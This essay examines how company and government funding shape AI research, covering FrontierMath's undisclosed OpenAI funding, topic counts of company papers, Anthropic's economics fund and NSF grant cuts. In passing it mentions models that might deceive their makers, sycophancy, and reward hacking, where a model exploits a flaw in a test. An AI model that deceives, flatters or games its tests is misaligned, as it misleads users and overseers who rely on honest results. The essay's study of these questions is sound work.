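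By December 2024 six of the 16 planned papers had appeared, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. For one of them, researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and found close to no effect on polarisation. Meta again said this showed little impact. Matthew Gentzkow, a co-author, said the study couldn't show whether social media causes polarisation over a decade. Meta had kept its promise not to block the papers, but it had never promised a second round, and Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, report that it had no plans to allow a similar project for the 2024 election.

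### What carries over to AI

The comparisons in medicine were possible because many trials had measured the same kind of outcome, such as whether patients recovered. Social media research lacks a shared measure like this. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Trials can miss harm that spreads through a whole society, because a teenager who quits an app for a month still goes to school with people who use it.

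Some AI harms are easy to test for. Anyone with access to a model can check in an afternoon whether it explains how to make a poison, or gives an essay a lower mark when the name on it changes. Such results are easier to check than most drug trials. Effects on loneliness, skills and political polarisation are harder to settle, much like the Facebook questions, and a company could point to small null results for years. AI models also change within months, so few studies examine the same product. A review like Cochrane's, comparing company-funded and independent work on one question, would therefore be hard to assemble even if the bias were large.

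AI companies have more control over the thing being studied than tobacco companies had, but less than Meta has with Facebook. Scientists could show that smoke causes disease without a tobacco company's consent. Researchers can also pay to question a commercial AI model without the company's participation, which was never possible with Facebook's feed. But the company can change the model during the study, as Meta changed the feed, and the researchers may not find out. For research on how people actually use a chatbot, the situation is nearly the same as with Meta. In their earlier paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the position of technology companies to one in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

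AI differs from the older industries most in what the funder hopes to find. No tobacco company gained from evidence that smoking kills. Some frontier AI companies pay for research into how their own kind of product could become dangerous, and they may sincerely want the results published. They may also benefit, because warnings about a powerful technology draw attention to its power, support a reputation for caution, and can encourage rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. So whether a company-funded paper finds danger or safety is not enough to show whether it is independent.

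Which findings an AI company would prefer probably depends on the danger being studied. Evidence that some future model might deceive its makers could help a company that markets itself as careful, while evidence that its current chatbot makes teenagers lonelier would drive customers away. A study that grouped both under "AI risk" could miss bias in research on the chatbot because the company was open about the future model. The soft-drink researchers could assume that every sugar company wanted the same answer. Anyone repeating their method for AI would have to work out which answer each company would have liked on each question.

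## What is known about company influence on research about AI?

Dozens of papers in medicine sort studies by who paid for them and compare their conclusions. For AI, most of the evidence comes from individual cases, counts of the topics that researchers choose, and interviews. Cases and topic counts can show what a company put in a contract or which subjects its researchers don't study, but they don't measure how often company-funded papers reach conclusions that suit the company. They therefore don't provide an AI equivalent of Cochrane's figure of 1.27 for drug trials.

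### FrontierMath

One well-documented case concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) that tests mathematical ability. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the list of notable AI models, released it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it, so that none could have been in a model's training data. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

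OpenAI paid for a math benchmark made by Epoch AI and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI did not acknowledge OpenAI's funding in its paper on the benchmark until it posted a new version. It had told only some of the mathematicians who contributed that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, explained the arrangement in January 2025, after a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. The contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

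Epoch AI then published more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 to check whether a model did as well on problems whose answers its developer had never seen. It also promised to try to tell contributors to future projects, from the start, who was paying and who could see their work.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that has seen a test can benefit in subtler ways, such as choosing training material that resembles it. Outsiders also could not check a verbal promise. The secrecy was unfair to the mathematicians too, some of whom might have refused the work or asked for more money if they had known who the client was.

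Epoch AI ran its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch AI published this score, which was less than half the one its funder, OpenAI, had advertised. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because the two tests used different sets of problems and Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend strictly controlling access to test questions and testing AI systems outside frontier AI companies. They name Epoch AI among the organizations that already do some of this work. By that standard, withholding 50 solutions from OpenAI was a sensible step, but the company could still see the other 250.

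### What companies and universities study

Contracts like Epoch AI's rarely become public, but anyone can count published papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. It covered papers from January 2020 to March 2025 about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. An OpenAI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

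Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, universities had 3,578 papers and companies had 1,527. Their unadjusted total is 9,439, but this may count the safety papers twice, because it matches the sum of their figures for all papers and for safety papers.

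Strauss and colleagues' main result is that company research has increasingly concentrated on the period before a model's release. Companies mostly study ways of testing models and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems after release, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. None of the matching papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

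Companies wrote 30% of all the papers, so if they favoured no subject, they would have written roughly 30% of the papers on each. The table compares that expectation with the actual counts for seven of the eight areas, leaving out copyright, which had only five papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Company papers expected at a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 19 |
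| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 18 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 13 |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Companies wrote about half as many papers on medicine and misinformation as their overall share would predict, and about two-thirds as many on finance. They wrote almost exactly their share on persuasion and flattery, and 50% more than their share on accuracy. Companies may prefer problems that they can fix in the model, where a fix also makes the product easier to sell. The numbers don't fit well with companies simply avoiding embarrassing subjects, because a chatbot that invents facts also embarrasses its maker.

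Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of the pattern, but they also attribute it to a belief, common in parts of the field, that the gravest danger is the model itself becoming uncontrollable. Someone who holds that belief would study alignment rather than hiring software even with no product to sell. A division of labour could also explain part of the gap, since universities have medical schools and companies have unreleased models to test. Companies may study some problems without publishing the work. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

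The biggest limitation is that Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by where the authors worked. A professor with a large Google grant counts as a university author, so the comparison can't show whether company money changes what professors study. University researchers also wrote very little about high-risk uses, even though their employers don't sell chatbots. Company funding might partly explain this, but so might the difficulty of getting data. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval before publication, but they cite no source.

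A similar pattern appears in research on digital platforms. Al Bayan's *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times column on whether money and data are a trap for economists, describes a recent study of European papers that used platforms' data. Those papers focused disproportionately on consumers and neglected subjects such as workers' rights. The data might again explain this focus, since platforms record what their customers buy in far more detail than how their workers live.

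Commentators often claim more than such counts can support. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, argues that companies steer science by rewarding convenient work with salaries, promotion and prestige, without needing to punish dissent. This is plausible and resembles industrial selection. But one of Varma's main figures, the nearly $34 billion invested in companies building language models in 2024, provides little evidence about which grants professors apply for.

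### What researchers say

Interviews give some idea of why academics write so little about AI's effects on people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and surveys. They found most of their participants through a 2026 conference that brings the two fields together. Researchers in every discipline valued such work more than their current practice suggests.

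Money is part of the reason. One interviewee had fully planned a study of how people interact with AI but dropped it after losing a major grant, because it would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Survey participants rated lack of funding as an obstacle at 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, just behind lack of time at 2.6. A company that wanted to discourage research on loneliness would therefore hardly need to do anything, since a department that can afford 300 computational papers may be unable to afford one good experiment with people.

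Several interviewees blamed their own universities. Some had supervisors who opposed working with human subjects. One doctoral student described slipping the topics that mattered to them into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Bo and colleagues also criticise funders for aiming their calls at technical work, citing OpenAI's Superalignment grants and a programme run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. If a government and a company both favour technical proposals, the preference can't come only from a wish to protect a product.

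Three interviewees questioned the rigour or neutrality of companies' research. One of them, a manager at a European non-profit, thought that companies have a business reason to make their models look robust, and that people believe companies too readily because they employ the best scientists. Two others, including the only interviewee who worked in industry, worried about the influence of commercial interests on the field.

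These are opinions from a small group. The volunteers were probably already keen on research with people, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge, and the criticism mostly concerned companies' own studies, not studies by professors with company grants. One interviewee also described distrust of universities, saying people in AI safety may be prejudiced against them because they think much of the good research has come from elsewhere.

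### Anthropic's economics agenda

Anthropic's $200 million economics fund has a $1 million minimum, so it will not directly pay for studies that cost $300,000, although its total would cover more than 600 of them. The company has published what it wants to fund, so readers can check which questions it included and left out.

Anthropic's $200 million fund for research on AI's economic impact grew out of its policy proposals. In June 2026 the company recommended government responses to three levels of disruption, defined by US unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The rate at the time was 4.3%, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026). Anthropic says the fund will support research on those proposals and on other open questions, so some of the money will pay outsiders to test policies the company has already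 recommended.

The agenda has five priorities:

- how firms bring AI into the workplace
- retraining and other help for people who have to change jobs
- income support for people whom AI puts out of work
- giving workers a financial stake in AI's growth
- public spending, for example on jobs in teaching and community health

Anthropic lists 17 kinds of project under these headings. If it split the money evenly, each kind would get about $12 million, enough for one or two projects at the fund's preferred size. A single team's choice of method could therefore determine what governments learn about a policy. Anthropic will also pay for pilots where it thinks randomised trials would add little, and a pilot without a comparison group is easier to present as a success.

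Some of the questions are awkward for Anthropic. The company invites comparisons of taxes on corporate profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, to find which would most help workers and households. It also mentions a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for their models' output. Such a tax would apply directly to what Anthropic sells. The company also asks how each tax would affect the adoption of AI. A finance ministry would want to know that too, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because its sales depend on adoption.

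All 17 kinds of project assume that AI will spread and look for ways to adapt to it. None would study whether governments should slow the use of AI in some jobs or keep it out of others. A tax on automation comes closest, since it would make replacing workers more expensive. Anthropic welcomes ambitious ideas outside its priorities, so an economist could still propose a study of slower adoption, but the company says it is more likely to fund projects that fit those priorities.

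Neither the agenda nor the fund's web page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, identifies who will choose the projects or specifies whether the company can review a paper before publication. The agenda refers applicants to a separate request for proposals. Anthropic wants grantees to share what they are learning publicly at key milestones, which would make it harder to suppress an unwelcome result later. It was more explicit about independence in its $5 million programme on users' well-being, saying that grantees "will work fully independently".

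OpenAI, which reviews publication by the economists in its exchange, also limits what they can see. Its *Economic Research Exchange request for proposals* rules out sharing users' conversations under any circumstances. That protects privacy, but it means that an economist can't read the conversations in which a manager gives a junior employee's work to ChatGPT. OpenAI gives priority to researchers who have already published on their proposed topic. This is a normal way to judge competence, but it also lets the company look up an applicant's methods and views before deciding, which is enough to make industrial selection possible.

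Critics of this funding object mainly to the questions it favours. In the New York Times in September 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans wrote that AI companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell's Programmable Mutter commentary on the article, applies this criticism to both OpenAI and Anthropic. The agenda largely supports the criticism, since every kind of project it lists concerns adjustment.

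Farrell goes further than the article and suspects that the companies are funding social science partly because the expansion of AI is unpopular and they want to make it easier to accept. Farrell presents this as a guess. The companies' choices matter more because they were offering money while the Trump administration was cutting federal funding for the social sciences. Matias (2026) shared the article on Mastodon and highlighted its warning that industry funding without federal funding "will skew public debate". The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor (2026) was also critical, asking in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* what the "funding-starved" social sciences would lose by accepting Anthropic's offer.

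The companies' defenders mostly respond to a different criticism, that money distorts results. According to Al Bayan, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, argues that its economists can't hide bad news because they commit to a method in advance. Others in the column point out that AI companies share more data than earlier technology companies did, and that economists protect their reputations, especially the many who are only on leave from universities. One researcher thinks grants from companies such as OpenAI are too small to make leading academics change or withhold a finding.

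The last point is reasonable for a $25,000 grant from OpenAI's exchange. It is much weaker for an award of $5 million to $30 million, which could pay a research team for years. Fixing the method in advance is a good safeguard if outsiders can see the plan, but it only protects research on questions that someone has already chosen to study. The column raises the question of whether a company would support researchers who warn that AI reduces investment in skills as eagerly as those who think it helps people start businesses. Anthropic's first awards should provide some evidence, particularly if the company publishes a list of the proposals it rejected.

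### Unwelcome results from company-supported research

Companies do sometimes support research that reaches conclusions they don't welcome. Epoch AI's low score for o3 is one example. Another is a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 adults that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. Bo and colleagues cite it as one of the large recent studies of emotional reliance on AI. People who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it, and they socialised less with other people.

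OpenAI took part in the study and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, but the result was still published. That counts against the idea that the company suppresses every awkward finding. The study doesn't establish that talking longer made people lonelier, though. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it also couldn't show how they would have fared without one, which is closer to what worries parents.

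Companies also publish unflattering work by their own staff. Strauss and colleagues credit Anthropic with research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Both are faults in the kind of product Anthropic sells, but the company can fix them, so it is hard to tell how unwelcome the findings were.

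A few critical papers don't rule out a strong bias. Some industry-funded drug trials also go against the sponsor's product, but they don't prove that drug money is harmless. Measuring the bias requires comparing how often supported studies and similar unsupported studies reach critical conclusions. For AI, that would take a complete list of the projects a company had funded, including those that never led to a paper. Grantees in OpenAI's programme on teenagers don't have to publish, so even a careful count of published papers could miss disappointing results.

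## Is public funding safer or more neutral?

Public money is more neutral than OpenAI's for research on questions like whether ChatGPT makes lonely teenagers lonelier, because the US National Science Foundation (NSF) doesn't sell a chatbot and would lose no customers if the answer were yes. Public money also used to look safer, because NSF seldom ended a grant while the researcher was doing the work as agreed. But in the spring of 2025 it ended more than 1,700 grants, most of them because the subject no longer fit its priorities, and it has awarded far fewer new ones since.

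### From call to renewal

NSF announces a funding opportunity, and researchers have at least 90 days to submit a proposal through their university. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator at NSF, checks that the proposal follows the rules and then asks outside experts to assess it, a process called merit review. The reviewers consider what the project could add to knowledge (intellectual merit) and what it could do for society (broader impacts). The programme officer weighs their opinions and other considerations, such as what NSF already funds, and recommends an award or a refusal to a division director. If the director approves an award, a separate grants office commits the money. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months.

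NSF tells rejected applicants much more than a company would. It sends them an explanation and copies of the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed, and they can ask for most of the rest of the file. If they think the review was unfair, they can ask NSF to reconsider. They can also revise the proposal substantially and resubmit it.

Grant recipients send NSF annual reports, a final report, and a short summary of the outcomes for the public. Grants typically last about three years, and NSF has no duty to continue them. Researchers can apply for renewal, but their proposals go through merit review again and compete with other proposals.

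NSF merit review used to require at least three outside reviews for most proposals. In December 2025 NSF lowered the minimum to two, to reduce staff workload and clear a backlog, according to a notice from the University of Utah. McKenzie (2026) reports in *FYI science policy briefs* that in some cases only one of the two has to come from outside NSF. A single reviewer who dislikes an unfamiliar method can therefore hurt a proposal more than before.

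In Britain, ministers are further from individual funding decisions. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of the country's computer science, lets applicants answer reviewers' comments before a panel ranks the proposals. Under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, ministers must have regard to the Haldane principle, which holds that decisions on individual proposals should follow an assessment of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. Ministers can still choose how much money goes to AI, and a duty to "have regard" is weaker than a ban. But a minister who wanted to cancel individual projects would have to explain how that complied with the law.

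### The rule on agency priorities

A regulation that applies across US federal agencies, 2 CFR 200.340, lists the ways a grant can end early. The agency can end it if the recipient breaks the terms or both sides agree, and the recipient can give it up. According to the current text in eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, the agency can also end a grant under the award's own terms, including "if an award no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". It can use that last ground only "to the extent authorized by law", and it must state its termination provisions clearly in the award.

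The clause does not specify whether it means the agency's priorities when it made the award or its priorities now. Suppose NSF funds a study of online rumours in 2023, and new leaders decide in 2025 that they don't want such work. If current priorities count, the agency can end the study even if the researcher has done everything promised. If only the original priorities count, the agency could use the clause mainly against projects that had drifted from their purpose.

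On the first reading, an NSF grant is revocable support, like a company's credits. A university draws on the grant as it spends, and the government keeps the balance. When NSF ends a grant over its priorities, it pays the costs incurred up to the termination date, so the university has to find the rest of a student's stipend elsewhere. A gift that Google has already paid is therefore harder to take away than an NSF grant.

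### The terminations of 2025

In a statement of priorities published on 18 April 2025, NSF said it would no longer support projects whose impact was limited to particular groups, such as women or ethnic minorities, unless the group was intrinsic to the research question. In its guidance, NSF (2025) also ruled out research aimed at combating misinformation in ways that could infringe Americans' free speech and promote a "preferred narrative" on matters of public debate.

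NSF's first wave of terminations ended more than 400 grants worth around $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Nearly two dozen of them funded disinformation research, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems and a cybersecurity scholarship scheme. By 21 May NSF had reported more than 1,700 terminations, including nearly 200 at Harvard as part of a wider action against the university, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations as Layoffs and Closure of Division of Equity* (2025). About 800 were in the science education directorate and nearly 300 in the social science directorate. In 2025 as a whole, NSF and the National Institutes of Health ended or froze more than 3,800 grants with about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming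 extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

One of the cancelled grants paid for work on AI literacy, or helping people understand AI. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, held three NSF grants and told the New York Times that this was the one that had seemed "totally safe" (Miller and Zimmer, 2025). It ended more than a year early, and NSF gave Fiesler no official explanation.

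Agencies later acknowledged in court that they had used keyword searches and had cut University of California grants that expressed, or were presumed to express, views the administration disfavoured, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* (2026). CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026) reports that the researchers' lawyers said NSF had ended ecology projects unrelated to social policy because they used the word "diversity", including one called "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity".

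NSF refused to consider appeals, reasoning that it had not accused these researchers of doing anything wrong, so they had no accusation to dispute. As a result, researchers could contest a decision only if NSF had accused them of breaking the rules.

These terminations also give researchers a reason to avoid certain words and topics in advance. An ecologist can easily replace "diversity" with "variety", but someone who studies how chatbots spread election rumours can't hide the subject so easily and may pick another one. No company has publicly treated researchers who study AI in a comparable way.

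### What the courts have decided

Six University of California researchers sued federal agencies over terminated grants in June 2025, in *Thakur v. Trump*. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the agencies had probably ended grants because of the views they saw in the research, and ordered them to reinstate grants across the university. By the end of that month NSF was restoring 114 awards, but it did not extend their end dates, so researchers who had lost weeks of work had to apply for more time.

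In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order 3 to 0. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, with no recorded dissents. The order therefore stands while the case continues. The NSF and humanities grants it covers had about $59 million left to spend, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants related*.

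D. John Sauer, the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, told the justices that the government may choose what to fund and may promote favoured viewpoints, "including by disbursing public funds to private entities". This is a serious argument, since voters elect governments partly to set priorities, and no government could fund every subject. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants* (2026) reports that the appeals court distinguished declining to fund a programme from cutting off particular people within it because of their views. This distinction protects researchers who already hold grants much better than it protects their research topics, because an agency that wants no more research on misinformation can probably stop inviting it.

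The protection is also limited. In other cases the Supreme Court had ruled that claims over cancelled grants must go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and doesn't normally order an agency to resume a grant. The appeals court therefore considered only the free-speech claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump's plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026). Courts elsewhere don't have to follow its decision, although the researchers' lawyer Claudia Polsky expects them to find it persuasive. Professors at the California State University system sued over their own NSF grants in October 2026.

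A second ruling, issued by a federal court in Massachusetts on 17 July 2026, deals directly with the priorities clause. In a case brought by several states, the court held that agencies can't end an award solely because of priorities they adopted after making it. It reasoned that the regulation requires agencies to announce a programme's goals before they make awards, and that states must know the conditions on federal money when they accept it. But the ruling didn't restore any funds, and agencies can still change their priorities for future grants, according to National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026).

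Researchers who won in court may still lose funding. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley over alleged failures to disclose foreign funding, which the researchers say they never received. NSF had ended two of the 18 in 2025 and restored them under Judge Lin's order, according to *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026), written for Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled grants. Ross suspects that the agency is targeting Berkeley because its researchers fought back successfully.

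In May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) proposed going further. Under its plan, political appointees would approve grants, and agencies could end active ones at any time based on their priorities (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). NSF planned to adopt similar rules but dropped them in late October after receiving more than 3,200 comments. It will reconsider once the OMB finishes its own rule, but Congress has barred further action on that rule until 11 December (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*).

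### A steady budget and fewer grants

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, slightly less than the $8.826 billion it had in 2025, although the White House had asked for about $3.9 billion. The 2027 request would end funding for the directorate that supports the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to Political Science Now's *A Review and Analysis of the FY2027 President's Budget Request*. Congress will decide whether to cut the funding, but researchers have already sued over the directorate's planned phase-out. The directorate funds 64% of US research in the social sciences, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*.

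The number of new NSF grants has fallen much faster than the agency's budget. NSF made about 11,380 awards a year from 2021 to 2024 and about 8,650 in 2025, according to Grant Witness data reported in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026). In August 2026, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report, put the year's likely total at about 6,100, the lowest since the early 1980s. By early July, the computing directorate, which funds much of NSF's AI research, had made 474 awards, compared with an average of 838 by that point in earlier years.

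Part of the reason is that NSF moved $1 billion into a central account, mostly for a programme of large projects in areas such as advanced materials and AI. It also now commits the full amount of most grants at the start instead of year by year. That protects winners from a budget cut in the second year but leaves less money for new grants this year.

In fiscal 2025 NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals and made 8,377 competitive awards, a success rate of 19%, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request*. If NSF evaluated as many proposals in 2026 and funded about 6,100, the rate would be 14%. NSF also tells researchers that they submit an average of 2.3 proposals for each award, but that figure is probably too encouraging because it seems to leave out people who never won. Across all applicants in 2025, there were more than five proposals for every award.

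Winning a grant has also become slower and less certain. One university told Agarwal that its successful proposals had waited an average of 395 days. At another, NSF told a researcher that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but the grants never came. The researcher had to let a senior postdoc and a full-time assistant go. In its guidance, NSF warns applicants not to treat a programme officer's word as a commitment.

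### Public and company support compared

The table compares an NSF grant with typical company support for research on that company's AI models.

| | NSF grant | Company support |
|---|---|---|
| Is the funder the party studied? | No, unless the study concerns the government's own use of AI | Yes |
| Who selects? | NSF staff, usually after outside experts review the proposal | Usually company staff and advisers |
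| Why can the funder end an award? | Breach, agreement or priorities, within limits that courts are still setting | Whatever the terms allow, sometimes any reason |
| Can the researcher appeal? | Not within NSF over priorities, but the researcher can sue | Sometimes to a help desk, and some terms rule out claims |
| Is there a public record? | Yes for awards, but an incomplete one for terminations | Usually only what the company announces |

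NSF does better on all five points, though by less than it would have before 2025. Merit review, for example, no longer guarantees that experts have the main say. NSF has returned proposals that didn't match its priorities, even after review, and some universities report that high-scoring proposals have gone unfunded.

The largest remaining difference is that the law protects a public funder's critics more than a company's. The First Amendment limits the government but not companies. University of California researchers could therefore argue that an agency had punished their views, and they won a court order that restored their grants. If OpenAI ended a psychologist's credits because it disliked a paper, the psychologist could sue only if OpenAI had broken a contract or a law, and most credit terms promise very little.

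Public award records also make cuts to public funding easier to trace. NSF did not update its list of terminated grants between June 2025 and May 2026, and its suspensions don't appear in public grant records. But the original awards are public, so Grant Witness could work out what was missing. Scott (2026), in *NSF grant data update*, estimated that $762 million was unspent on NSF grants still terminated in June 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI could make a similar estimate for the safety grants it announced in 2023.

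NSF's advantage on continuity is smaller. Its grants usually last longer than a company's credits, but a researcher who wants to continue after three years faces a competition that rejects about four in five proposals. If a company renewed one-year awards at the 80% rate from the earlier example, its researchers would have a 51% chance of still having support in the fourth year, while those who held an NSF grant and made one application for another would have a 19% chance. Over six years, the first group could expect 3.7 years of support on average. The second could expect almost the same:

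3 + 3 × 0.19 ≈ 3.6 years.

Researchers can improve their chances at NSF by applying more than once. Two applications with a 19% chance each would give a 34% chance of at least one award, and three would give 47%. Researchers who have already done good work on a grant may do better than the average applicant. Still, a company that likes a researcher's work can offer steadier support than NSF, especially for a project that needs a little money every year.

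Researchers turned down by NSF have normally lost to other proposals in a competition where nobody gains from silencing a particular result, but a company may drop a researcher because of their findings. Bad luck in an open competition affects friendly and critical researchers about equally, so it reduces the number of studies without biasing them towards the company.

This argument fails where NSF won't fund a subject. A misinformation researcher could have no chance of funding from NSF and a much better chance from a technology company, which would give them more reason to study misinformation in a way that suits the company.

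### When private money replaces public money

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues examined what happened to university researchers who lost federal money. They linked grant records from 22 universities to patents, publications and career data from the US Census Bureau, and looked at large, temporary cuts to federal funding in the narrow field where each researcher already worked. Cuts to a whole field are largely unrelated to the merits of any one researcher in it, so changes in that person's output afterwards are better evidence of the funding's effect than a comparison of well-funded and poorly funded laboratories.

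After the federal funding cuts, researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies, but they produced more patents. The papers they no longer wrote tended to be of higher quality. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the study by Babina, He and colleagues, found that private funding made up for a fall in the federal share and had the opposite effects to federal funding. Researchers with a higher federal share were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company.

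One likely reason is ownership. Companies tend to negotiate control over the inventions they fund, while government funding usually keeps results open, according to Columbia Business School, where Babina worked on the study. Patents can lead to useful products, but other scientists can build on a published finding without asking permission.

The comparison with AI is loose. Google and Amazon claim no ownership of results under their main academic awards, so a shift to their money might not increase patenting. Babina and colleagues also measured what researchers produced, not whether their conclusions suited the funder. Their work does establish that research changes when private money replaces public money. An AI company may gain similar control over research through credits that run only its own models, or through a project that needs its data.

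The cuts that Babina and colleagues studied were also temporary and confined to narrow fields. In 2026, awards were down in every part of NSF, and companies won't fill all the gaps. By late August the social science directorate had made 84 new awards, about 11% of its average, according to Wen. Most were in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and none were in sociology, political science or economics. Anthropic's $200 million fund could more than replace the lost money for economists who study how workers adjust to AI. It does nothing for economists who study other subjects, such as farm prices, and it gives those who can switch subjects a strong reason to do so.

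### Do governments have a stake in AI too?

Governments buy AI systems, promote the industry and write its rules, so a public funder may also want a particular answer. Each role affects research differently.

The conflict of interest is clearest when a government studies its own purchases. According to Mint, the New York Times reported in March 2026 that officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, had relied on ChatGPT to decide which humanities grants to target. A study of how well ChatGPT did that job would test both OpenAI's product and the government's conduct. Funding from either would create a conflict of interest, so a charity or a foreign agency would be a better funder.

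The government's promotion of AI mainly affects which research questions get money. NSF lists AI among the administration's priorities, along with quantum computing and biotechnology, and can favour AI projects without favouring any company's product. A project that tests whether chatbots harm teenagers also counts as AI research. But the end of Fiesler's grant suggests that AI research isn't safe merely because the government wants more of it. An administration that wants people to adopt AI might also prefer projects that build new tools over projects on whether schools should use them.

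A government that regulates AI might want evidence of harm to justify new rules, or evidence of safety to avoid them. That preference can change after an election. Governments can fund research that sets out to find harm. *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has been paying for research on vaccine injuries and the dangers of 5G mobile networks. Researchers who won grants by promising to find harm from AI would be no more independent than those who promised to find none.

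These are real conflicts, but for a study of ChatGPT they are weaker than OpenAI's. NSF has no product at risk, doesn't control access to the model and doesn't review a paper before publication. Governments also differ. In the large study of AI conference papers, the most common funders were European, and NSF's change of priorities in 2025 did not cancel any British grants. But a department that relies on one government faces a risk that no single AI company poses, because one government decision can end grants in many fields in the same week.

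A mix of public and company money protects researchers only when the funders want different things. In misinformation research, they may not. NSF has stopped funding much of this work, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that ties to technology companies were already unusually common in research on why people share false claims. Researchers who want to study the role of platforms or chatbots in spreading those claims may have to seek money from charities or from abroad.

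## Is it enough to disclose company funding?

Disclosing company funding is easy and worth requiring, but readers still have to work out how much the money mattered, and they learn nothing about the studies a company chose not to fund. Most scientific journals already ask authors about conflicts of interest, but philosophy journals seldom do. In July 2026, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to start.

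### The open letter to philosophy journals

O'Connor and Callender want every philosophy journal to make authors disclose any tie that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. Their list, reprinted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications*, covers both financial and non-financial ties. The financial ties are jobs, consulting, grants and investments. The non-financial ones include unpaid consulting, past affiliations, close personal relationships with a company's employees, and free access to its data or models.

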